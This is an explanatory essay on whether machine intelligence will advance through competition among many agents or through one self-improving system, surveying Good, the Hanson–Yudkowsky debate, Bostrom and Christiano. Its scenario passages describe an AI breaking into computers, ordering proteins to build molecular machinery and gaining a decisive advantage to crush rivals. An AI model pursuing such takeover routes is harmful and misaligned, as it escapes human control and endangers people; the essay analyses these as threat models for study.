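# Will machine intelligence grow through competition among many agents or through one system improving itself?

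## The two pictures and the questions that divide them

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) hold two broad pictures of how machines might come to exceed human ability. In one, ability builds up by trial and error across many competing programs, firms and research groups. This mechanism is taken from evolutionary biology, and technology has developed in much the same way. In the other, a single system or project gets better at improving itself and soon surpasses all the others. This picture goes back to an argument, only a few sentences long, that a British statistician made in the 1960s.

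Policy researchers already consider the second mechanism worth watching. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND and named how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They add that the assumptions behind long timelines would need revision if AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research. (Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND text; the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) This indicator measures how strong the feedback is, but not whether it runs inside one company or across a whole industry, which is half of the disagreement between the two pictures.

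### Evolution in three parts

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (selection), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (inheritance). While all three hold, the population changes. Inheritance doesn't require genes, since it can also happen through culture. Selection can also occur without scarcity. For example, two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

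Lewontin's simplest example is a test-tube experiment. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed a strand of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information in some viruses, with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors supplied the variation. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. With it, the original doubles ten times in 41 minutes and the mutant about twenty, so a mutant that starts as one molecule in a thousand ends up in the majority. Nobody designed the mutant, and it spread because it was copied faster. The evaluator, as the term is used here, is whatever determines which variant stays. In this experiment it was speed of copying, and elsewhere it may be a test suite, a market, a rival or plain survival.

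In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the commercial example of rival makers of lawnmowers or mobile phones. The firms release different models, buyers prefer some of them, and next year's models build on the ones that sold. Firms also inherit designs from their rivals. Hanson notes that the more competitors can learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best, and the smaller the gap between the best firm and the rest.

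An important difference between the phone makers and the RNA is that the phone makers' engineers have a reason for each change before they make it. Selection in the broad sense is any process that produces variants, whether by accident or by thought, keeps those that do better, and builds later variants on them.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, which then contributes more. The classic statement is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper by the statistician Irving John Good that later writers usually date to 1965. It runs in four steps:

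1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. The better machines can do the same in their turn, so ability climbs in an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends its quotation there. The longer version that Gizmodo printed adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good still favored building the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

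The first three steps follow almost from the definition, and the argument depends mainly on the fourth. "Better" might mean one per cent better after a year's work, then another half a per cent after two more years, and a series like that never explodes. An intelligence explosion, in the usual sense of growth that speeds up, needs each gain to bring the next one sooner. Good also starts with a machine that has already passed every human at everything, so his argument doesn't cover how machines reach that point. Nothing in the four steps limits the machines to one owner, so a hundred firms could each have one.

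In practice the loop starts weakly, long before Good's machine exists. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to a chapter of *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company makes web search ten per cent faster and its staff spend about half a per cent of their working time searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, which no one would notice. Bostrom uses the word "crossover" for the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from outsiders' work on it. A project that speeds up most of what its staff do would be much closer to crossover than one that speeds up their searches.

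### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, debated the two pictures in a long series of blog posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use a set of tools to improve one another, keeps the main improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance and, if nothing would, why anyone should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to redesign itself would be improving the thing that does the improving, which earlier tools had barely touched. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

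Part of the trouble was that Hanson and Yudkowsky were measuring different things. Hanson tracked populations and resource use, which economists know how to count, while Yudkowsky tracked the production of improbably good designs, which has no agreed unit. Their argument does contain narrower questions that evidence can help answer: how fast selection works compared with design, whether a self-improvement loop sustains itself, whether the gains stay with whoever made them, and which kind of growth is more fragile.

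### How improvements are found and where they accumulate

The contrast between "evolution" and "self-improvement" involves two further questions, which people often treat as one. The first is how improvements come about. In blind trial, variants arise without regard to whether they will help, and the evaluator sorts them afterwards. With foresight, someone or something predicts which change will help and makes it. The second question is whether the gains accumulate in one place or in many. Any answer to one question is compatible with any answer to the other.

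| | Gains accumulate in one place | Gains accumulate in many places |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind trial** | Immune cells multiplying inside one body | Natural selection in separate wild populations |
| **Foresight** | UberTool improving its own tools in secret | Rival phone makers copying each other's best designs |

According to the theory of the immune system that Lewontin reports, the body has roughly 10,000 types of cell, each of which makes one antibody. A foreign substance that enters the body reacts with the matching type and stimulates those cells to multiply. No part of the body works out in advance which antibody it will need, but this trial and error happens within a single organism, which keeps the result.

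People usually place the two pictures at opposite corners of the table, with blind trial in many places against foresight in one. But Hanson's firms employ designers, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about the columns, or whether improvement happens in many places or one. Even strong evidence that mutation is a slow way to find good designs does little to settle that disagreement. The difference between the rows, blind trial and foresight, is also a matter of degree, because an engineer with good reasons for ten ideas may still have to build all ten to learn which one works.

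Growth through competition among many agents could still be fast. Hanson forecast that after the next great change in growth, the world economy would double in about a month. At three per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. A single group that improves its own tools, meanwhile, may not advance quickly. Hanson's real-life candidate for UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out to build tools that would help it build better tools and showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

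Where AI growth happens and how fast it happens need separate terms. A takeoff is AI's rise from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, one system or project pulls ahead of the rest of the world combined. In a shared takeoff, many developers and systems advance together, whether quickly or slowly.

### Two ways to measure takeoff speed

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human level to radically superintelligent. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, sets out his scale, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The bands correspond to what people could do in the time available. Governments could pass laws and build institutions during a slow takeoff but could do very little during a fast one.

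The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval, and fast if the one-year doubling comes with no four-year doubling before it. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

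*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about one eightieth of what people did. AI alone therefore nearly doubled total output over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces just an eighth of what people do. Total output has not come close to doubling before then, so the takeoff counts as fast. The line between slow and fast takeoff in this example is at roughly threefold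 growth in AI output a year.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks someone will build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI before anyone builds the real thing. In his slow scenario, weaker systems have already changed the world by the time the transformative one arrives, so large effects may come sooner than in the fast scenario. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers predictably hear "slow" as "a long way off", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements.

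Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can also disagree about the same events. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world increases. Bostrom measures the first and Christiano the second. A laboratory could take a system from human level to far beyond it in a week and keep it off the market for years. That would be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure, even though world output had not yet changed.

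### Three senses of fragility

"Fragile", like "slow", is ambiguous, and people who say one kind of growth is more fragile than another may mean any of three things.

**The improvement process stalls or goes astray.** Engelbart's project stalled. Lewontin describes a case in mice where the process went astray. Certain gene variants get into more than their share of a carrier's sperm, so they spread even though males that inherit two copies are sterile. In a small population, every animal may end up with two copies, and the population dies out. Each step passed the test that governed the process, but that test was a bad guide to what the population needed to survive.

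If a single project relies on one design, one failure can bring it all down. Many agents spread that risk only to the extent that they differ, because firms that build on the same component share its faults. Hanson lists shared standards among the conditions that help competitors copy the best among them, but those standards would also let faults pass from one firm to the next.

**People cannot correct mistakes in time.** Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI greatly speeds up change, societies will not have time for "slow trial and error" in dealing with the consequences. People would then lose the ability to notice and correct mistakes, even if the growth process itself is working well. Good's condition about docility also belongs in this category.

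A self-improvement loop that keeps stalling will disappoint its builders, but each stall gives people time to examine what they have made. That is a relief to anyone worried about whether there will be a second chance to correct mistakes, since a loop that never stalls may leave no time to do so. Any claim that distributed growth is "robust" therefore needs to specify whether it means that the growth would continue or that the people living with it would survive.

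### Wanting or selection

Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, asks whether the way the future as a whole turns out will be better explained by someone having wanted it or by selective forces having favoured it. He makes the two answers exclusive: either someone was trying to produce the outcome or no one was. This question is close to that of one agent or many, but not the same. Wanting would explain the outcome if a handful of capable agents got what they wanted between them, but not if a single dominant company drifted into a future that none of its staff intended.

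As evidence for wanting, Kumar points to the enormous effect humans have had on the planet and to how reliably people bring about what they want by planning for it. As evidence for selection, he points out that biological and cultural evolution explain a great deal about which creatures and ideas are common today, and that the present world looks more like a competitive market than like one decision-maker. He thinks this will last only if no single entity races ahead of the rest and the long trend towards larger cooperating units, from multicellular life through tribes and firms to civilisations, reaches some limit. He regards the matter as unsettled.

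Advanced AI systems might also end selection on purpose. Error-correcting codes make exact copying easy, and a system that pursues goals has good reason to stop its copies from drifting. Selection requires variation, the first of Lewontin's three principles, so it would stop among identical copies. But exact copying preserves a system's code and may not preserve its goals if its way of reasoning keeps changing. Rival systems from different makers would also still differ from one another, even if each copied itself exactly, so selection could continue among them.

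## The case for one system that improves itself

Rival AI systems could keep competing as long as none of them gets far ahead. People who expect one system to win think a machine able to redesign itself would get far ahead, because no earlier process of improvement has had much power to improve its own methods. Yudkowsky (2013) sets out this argument at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He thinks it depends on what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking a mind gains, and how soon, when it puts effort into becoming better at thinking.

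### Evolution improved brains but not itself

Yudkowsky argues that natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout mammalian evolution, including while it turned ape brains into human ones. It relied on random mutation and the reshuffling of genes, without foresight, and underwent no change as basic as the earlier appearance of sex. Yet he sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement in hominid brains took ten times as long as the one before. He infers, though he admits this is hard to quantify, that intelligence rose roughly in proportion to total selection pressure, or somewhat faster.

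People have had more success than evolution at improving their own methods. Farming, science and computers each made later discoveries easier. But nobody could use those discoveries to give themselves a larger brain, faster neurons or better basic algorithms for thought. An AI might be able to make all of these kinds of improvements to itself.

Yudkowsky calls this change "folding in". Suppose that intelligence rises in proportion to the total effort spent on improving it. Steady effort from outside, which selection supplied, then makes intelligence grow linearly. If the mind itself supplies the effort, a mind twice as capable improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential even though the steps are as hard as before.

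One version of the argument relies only on speed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, recounts Yudkowsky's objection to the idea that Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, would keep its usual pace after superintelligence arrived. Minds that ran a million times as fast as human ones would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would cover the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in under 21 hours. Yudkowsky doubts that they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. Alexander agrees but adds that other inputs would limit progress at such speeds. Yudkowsky himself expects better algorithms to matter more than faster thought.

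Yudkowsky predicts "bottleneck or breakthrough" from the folded-in curve. A self-improving mind gets stuck if it is too weak to make worthwhile changes to itself, as every AI had when he wrote, and takes off if it is strong enough. Minds in between would make slow, steady progress, but he thinks that zone may be narrow and that any mind in it would be moving out of it. In the exchange that Alexander summarises, Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. How long the mediocre stage lasts depends on the width of Yudkowsky's zone. Hominid fossils can't be used to estimate that width, because no hominid redesigned its own brain and the fossils are evidence of how brains responded to selection from outside.

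### Returns on reinvestment, and how soon they arrive

Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of timing with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

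The neutron count grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of fission break down. The prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, gave a *k* of only 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going, so growth had to wait for the late ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. For AI, the counterpart of *k* is the reproduction number, the further improvement that one unit of improvement yields in the next round. Two loops with the same reproduction number can grow at very different speeds if they differ in generation time, the time a round takes. Yudkowsky uses the pile as a simple example and says he is not arguing that AI must behave like uranium.

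He describes three possible values for AI's *k*:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each equal gain in ability costs many times more work than the last, so returns go as the logarithm of the work. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3 units. Reinvest those, and the return on 1,003 units is 3.0013. The series has all but stopped after one step.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI adds to growth as clever people and new tools always have. No single system matters much beside a world economy of billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
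- **Explosion (prompt *k* well above 1).** An AI reinvests its gains in itself within a short time, and has no need to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky defends the last of these. He also argues that the AI would look for short rounds, because a rational investor compares rates of return per unit of time. An investment that multiplies its value by 1.001 in an hour is better than one that multiplies it by 100 in a year, provided the investor can reinvest the hourly gains, which compound to a factor of about 6,300 over the year. An AI with the choice would therefore rewrite its code before building chip factories. This holds only while such rewrites remain available, and Yudkowsky grants that improvements to code will eventually reach a ceiling. His argument requires the ceiling to be high enough that the AI can first solve some problem that gives it access to the physical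 world.

### Cascades, insight and spare hardware

A cascade is a series of improvements in which each makes the next possible. Most cascades stop, but Yudkowsky's scenario starts when a project at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government sets off one that keeps going.

Researchers might start the process by discovering something basic that lets their AI understand and redesign more of its own algorithms, so that its later changes to itself would bring larger gains. Yudkowsky also imagines the process starting without any such insight, in a "soup" of self-modifying programs that an evaluator sorts by fitness. The soup goes through several short cascades of self-improvement and then begins one that lasts. In that case, blind trial among many variants would produce the system that outpaces everyone else.

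Spare hardware is another possible trigger. An AI could immediately use any existing computers it can rent, buy or break into. Extra hardware also raises the value of better algorithms, since each improvement runs on more machines. Yudkowsky compares this with a million-dollar innovation that makes all of a company's processes one per cent better, which would be a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but a great one for a company worth a billion. A group with a promising but stalled design might run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power and push its reproduction number from below 1 to above 1. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

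Near the end of the cascade, the AI in his 2013 scenario learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery. Specialised programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold have since become very good at predicting protein structures. They did so without redesigning themselves, and their predictions have not led to molecular factories. Predicting protein structures took less general ability than the scenario implied, and getting from a solved scientific problem to control of the physical world looks harder than it implied.

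### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the relation between effort and difficulty into a single line:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is qualitative because intelligence has no agreed unit, but an example with invented numbers shows how it works.

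Suppose a system starts with 1 point of ability. Its builders apply 10 units of optimisation power throughout, and the system adds 1 unit for each point of its own ability. If recalcitrance is 10, ability grows at first by 11 ÷ 10, or 1.1 points a month. After about six months it reaches 10 points and is growing by 2 points a month. This is Bostrom's crossover, where the system contributes as much optimisation power as its builders do. By the time the system has 100 points, it supplies 100 of the 110 units, or 91 per cent. How long it takes to reach 100 points depends on how recalcitrance changes.

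| After crossover | Months from 10 points to 100 |
|---|---|
| Only the builders work; recalcitrance stays at 10 | 90 |
| The system works too; recalcitrance stays at 10 | 17 |
| The system works too; recalcitrance drops to 5 | 8.5 |
| The system works too; recalcitrance rises in step with ability | 73 |

In the bottom row, growth slows from 2 points a month to 1.1 even though the system does most of the work on itself, so crossover is not enough for an explosion. Past industries offer little help in choosing between the rows. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* looks for signs that improvement gets easier as effort accumulates, and notes that costs in many industries fall steadily as total production rises. But production in those industries doubles faster than costs halve, so the progress may come from ever more effort. Returns also often diminish when people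 keep optimising one system.

### The argument from human evolution

Believers in a sudden rise in machine intelligence can point to humans as one example of general intelligence. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', yet humans went to the Moon. Alexander notes that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with unremarkable results. The step to humans took about seven million years, a short time compared with the roughly 500 million since complex animals became common. Believers argue that a modest change to a mind can therefore bring an enormous gain, and that this may happen in AI development as abruptly as it did in evolution.

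Yudkowsky argues that most of the gain in intelligence from chimpanzee-like brains to human ones must have come from better algorithms, because evolution could have enlarged the brain quickly if size had been enough. He draws a more cautious conclusion from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the same thinking run on 19 per cent, and more thinking brought little advantage, selection would favour a smaller brain and put the saved energy into, say, the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. This is evidence against any theory on which every equal gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, though, as Yudkowsky says, it gives no figure for the returns.

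Part of the human advantage may also have been a one-time gain. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and language lets them accumulate knowledge across generations. If that explains the Moon landing, further improvement in individual brains might add much less. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just become able to share knowledge. For instance, people can't transfer a complete skill to one another, but AI systems could. He concedes, though, that going from no sharing to a little may bring more than going from a little to perfect sharing.

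*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes a different objection from Christiano. Chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could have made them much better at these things. Evolution also can't select traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation. When conditions changed and these skills became advantageous, they improved fast because nothing had developed them before. Alexander compares evolution to a company whose chief executive is so indifferent to profit that it designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then sees sales leap when it opens one. AI companies, by contrast, aim at usefulness all the time and would find such easy gains early.

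In the reply Alexander reports, Yudkowsky accepts that aiming at generality should change the shape of the curve, but insists that evolution wasn't selecting for nuclear engineering in humans either. Selection shaped human brains for chipping flint and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to be able to build reactors. So some designs gain abilities across whole fields at once, whatever the designer was aiming at.

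Ngo doubts that developers are as thorough as Christiano's reply needs them to be. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticising them. Researchers also write little of a modern system by hand. An automatic training process sets its internal details, which they understand poorly, and rewards whatever they can measure. They could therefore miss an important ability for much the same reasons that evolution did. Ngo adds that a smooth change can have an abrupt effect. If learners copy a skill correctly 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, it survives for twice as many steps on average, about twenty instead of ten. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and called Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

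*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap came from partly solving a problem that AI developers have already dealt with. It took evolution vast effort to produce brains that learn, but nearly everything each brain learned was lost when it died. The leap came when people began passing on some of what they had learned. On this account, today's AI training doesn't waste its effort in that way, so we shouldn't expect the same leap again.

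Alexander came to think that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't count for much, and that seems right. It shows that designs with very wide abilities exist and that a blind process can reach one. We can't infer a rate for AI from it, because the selection pressures, the way of passing on knowledge and the means of improvement were all different. The gain also spread through a species of many competing groups rather than staying with a single human, and the losers were other species that couldn't copy it.

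### Why the gain might stay in one place

The takeoff can be local only if competing developers, like the chimpanzees, can't copy the leader in time. Several differences between AI systems and firms make this conceivable.

A company that needs a thousand more experts must recruit them, train them or buy their services from another firm. A system that has learned a skill can copy itself. Yudkowsky pictures thousands of duplicate Einsteins who share thoughts directly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes adds that copies could merge what each has learned by combining the changes to their weights, the numbers that store a neural network's learning. Such a group would have little need for the contracts and meetings that coordinate human specialists, or for trade. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed how needing inputs from each other helps keep competitors level, because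 a winner's suppliers share in its gains. A system that makes its own inputs has no such suppliers, apart from whoever provides its chips and electricity.

Yudkowsky added "recursivity" to that list, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thinks it explains why Engelbart's tool-building team didn't take over anything, while human brains did. Engelbart's tools helped his staff write and share documents but didn't change their brains. Secrecy also matters. Engelbart had every reason to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values, each hoping to be first to something enormous, have much less reason to share their work. Any number of projects can use a good design, but once one AI has seized and defended a computer, the others can't use it.

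The faster ability grows, the larger the gap a small lead creates. A project six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom calls a large enough gap a decisive strategic advantage. By Byrnes's definition, an AI has one if it is able to crush or absorb all its competitors.

Christiano has suggested that earlier, well-behaved AI systems could make this harder by using up the world's "free energy". They could take the profitable opportunities, secure the vulnerable computers and teach people to resist manipulation, leaving a later system little to grow on. Byrnes answers that what counts as free energy depends on ability. Middling systems might leave nothing for others like them, but a far more capable one would still find openings everywhere. Splitting the rise into three or five stages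 wouldn't help, he argues, because at least one stage would be big enough to overwhelm whatever came before it. For one system to win this way, some stage must be very large and no rival can reach it at about the same time. Byrnes himself expects that once the method he fears is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it, so a single winner would have to get there first and act before the others arrived.

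### The laboratory as a single agent

In today's version of this picture, the "single agent" is often an AI company together with many copies of its best model, which do more and more of the research on the next one, rather than a lone program rewriting itself in secret. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote of smarter-than-human "agencies" so as to include well-coordinated groups. The copies fit that description as long as they pursue the same ends and keep their results inside the company.

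*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes an imaginary American company taking this approach. Byrnes says that Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect it to take millions of person-years of research to get from the first systems that look like general intelligence to superintelligence. Running many copies of the AI makes that possible within months. For example, 100,000 copies, each working thirty times as fast as a person, would do three million person-years of work in a year. In the terms of Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance is high and rises steeply, but optimisation power rises even more steeply.

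Byrnes expects a takeoff just as sharp for nearly the opposite reason. He believes intelligence has a fairly simple core that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. People invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Once someone works out such an algorithm, he thinks, getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He guesses that a human-level system could train and run on something like one gaming graphics card. Recalcitrance would be so low that takeoff would be sharp without any increase in optimisation power, and so without recursive self-improvement.

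This also puts Byrnes at odds with Yudkowsky, who has heavily emphasized AI becoming better than people at AI research. Byrnes says that by the time an AI is that good, the dangerous part is already over, since the same competence would carry over to every other field. Yudkowsky's recent book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has a different emphasis. The warning in its title applies whoever the builder is, and does not require that a laboratory automate its research first.

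| | Yudkowsky in 2013 | *AI 2027* | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pulls ahead** | An AI that redesigns itself | A company and its fleet of AI researchers | An AI of a new, brain-like kind |
| **Why growth is fast** | Gains go back into the mind that made them | A vast research effort outruns rising difficulty | The remaining problem is easy |
| **Hardware** | Whatever it can rent or take | Large data centres | Perhaps one graphics card for each human-level mind |
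| **Time to superintelligence** | Anything from seconds to years | Months | Zero to two years |

Byrnes's low estimate of the work involved is the weakest part of his case. The basic recipe for a language model is also short, yet turning the first ones into useful products took years of effort and a lot of computing power. He replies that language models start by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities early but makes further progress hard. A system that has to work everything out for itself, he argues, would be useless for a long time, and whatever finally brought it to human level would also take it beyond. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. But the rules of a board game determine exactly who has won, and most of what people want from intelligence has no such perfect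 measure of success.

The two modern versions also differ in what people could observe before the takeoff. If *AI 2027* is right, AI should do a growing share of the research inside the leading companies, and those companies, and perhaps outsiders, should be able to see this happening. Byrnes expects his new kind of AI to look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence, and probably to see no commercial use in between. A quiet period therefore can't count against his view, but it would look the same if he were wrong.

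## The case for many competing agents

People who expect growth through competition among many agents think ability is mostly a huge stock of knowledge, tools and working arrangements that many people have built up piece by piece. If so, a single system can't easily gather it alone, and growth happens across the whole economy. Supporters disagree about how fast that growth will be. Some expect AI to keep growth going at roughly the rates of recent decades. Others think the world economy could double in months or even weeks, with many firms and systems sharing the gains.

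### Many small innovations

Both forms share Hanson's argument about where growth happens. In his published debate with Yudkowsky, he divides an AI system into content and architecture. Content is its small, modular features, such as single facts, routines and tricks for spotting a pattern. Architecture is the basic design on which everything else depends. If AI improves mostly by gaining content, and developers follow common standards that let them share it, the whole industry might grow very fast, but one project would struggle to get far ahead. To do so, it would need a rapid series of powerful architectural insights that its rivals lacked. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought even that was "nowhere near enough" for a small team to overtake the world.

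The disagreement is about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large insights rather than many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson cites two kinds of evidence that progress is mostly not lumpy. Judged by citations per paper, progress isn't lumpy in any academic field. Research on innovation also finds that most of it consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one. But this evidence concerns innovation in general. Citations show how much attention a paper gets, which may differ from how much it would add to a machine's ability. A field that usually advances smoothly could also still contain one very large step.

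Hanson expects progress in small steps because he thinks minds are like cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people want to be near the people there. Nobody fully understands how the city produces that value, and much of its layout suits older technology such as horses and typewriters. Yet no one expects a theorist to design a city so good that everyone leaves the others for it. A city works because many details fit together, and changing one part upsets others, so gradual improvement is safer than a grand redesign. The comparison is weakest for a system that can test changes to itself, because an AI project can copy its software and test a thousand new versions overnight, which nobody can do with a city.

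He also drew on the experience of Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who in the 1980s wrote Eurisko, a program that could modify some of its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, though it soon stopped finding improvements. Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge. He then built Cyc, a vast collection of common-sense knowledge that his staff wrote by hand. He hoped it would eventually contain enough to read and learn on its own.

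Yudkowsky considered almost all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would have no knowledge of the real world. Hanson replied that the same treatment would leave a person unable to hold a conversation. Cyc never learned to read for itself. Later language models absorbed far more knowledge by applying a general learning method to a great mass of human text, which gives some support to each man.

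Yudkowsky answers more generally that a subject can look like a mass of details only because nobody has yet found the principle behind it. Alchemists, for example, memorised long lists of things to do with acids, and the work became much easier once chemists understood what they were doing. He also separates whether such insights about intelligence exist from how soon anyone will find them, and Hanson's evidence bears mostly on the second question. According to a summary in the same volume, Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10 per cent.

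Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether developers could share content. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs of different design that each see an apple for the first time will in effect store what they learn in different languages, so it's easier for each to learn from scratch than to use what the other has learned. Hanson answered that academic researchers neglect compatibility because they are rewarded for papers, while commercial software companies try much harder to match standards.

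### Know-how that no individual could work out

Hanson applied the same reasoning to human evolution, arguing that people came to dominate chimpanzees by accumulating insights through culture, without needing a big advance in brain design. Language let them pass on know-how precisely, and free hands gave them more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species can support enough of it.

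The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops this idea in detail, arguing that people survive on inherited know-how that no individual could have worked out. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid parts for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but slow poisoning might appear only years later. Someone who skipped the other steps would save hours of work and notice no harm. The full procedure survives because people copy it faithfully from their elders, without needing to know any chemistry.

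Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there and used about two dozen kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had hundreds more. Archaeological finds show that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,500 years ago.

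Henrich explained the losses with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but in a large group a few will do better than their teacher, and the best of them becomes the next generation's model. The average change in skill over a generation is

**−α + β(ln N + 0.577)**

where α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how widely learners' results vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. If α is eight times β, the skill holds steady in a group of about 1,700. If it is nine times β, the group needs about 4,600. With these invented numbers, an island of 4,000 people would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

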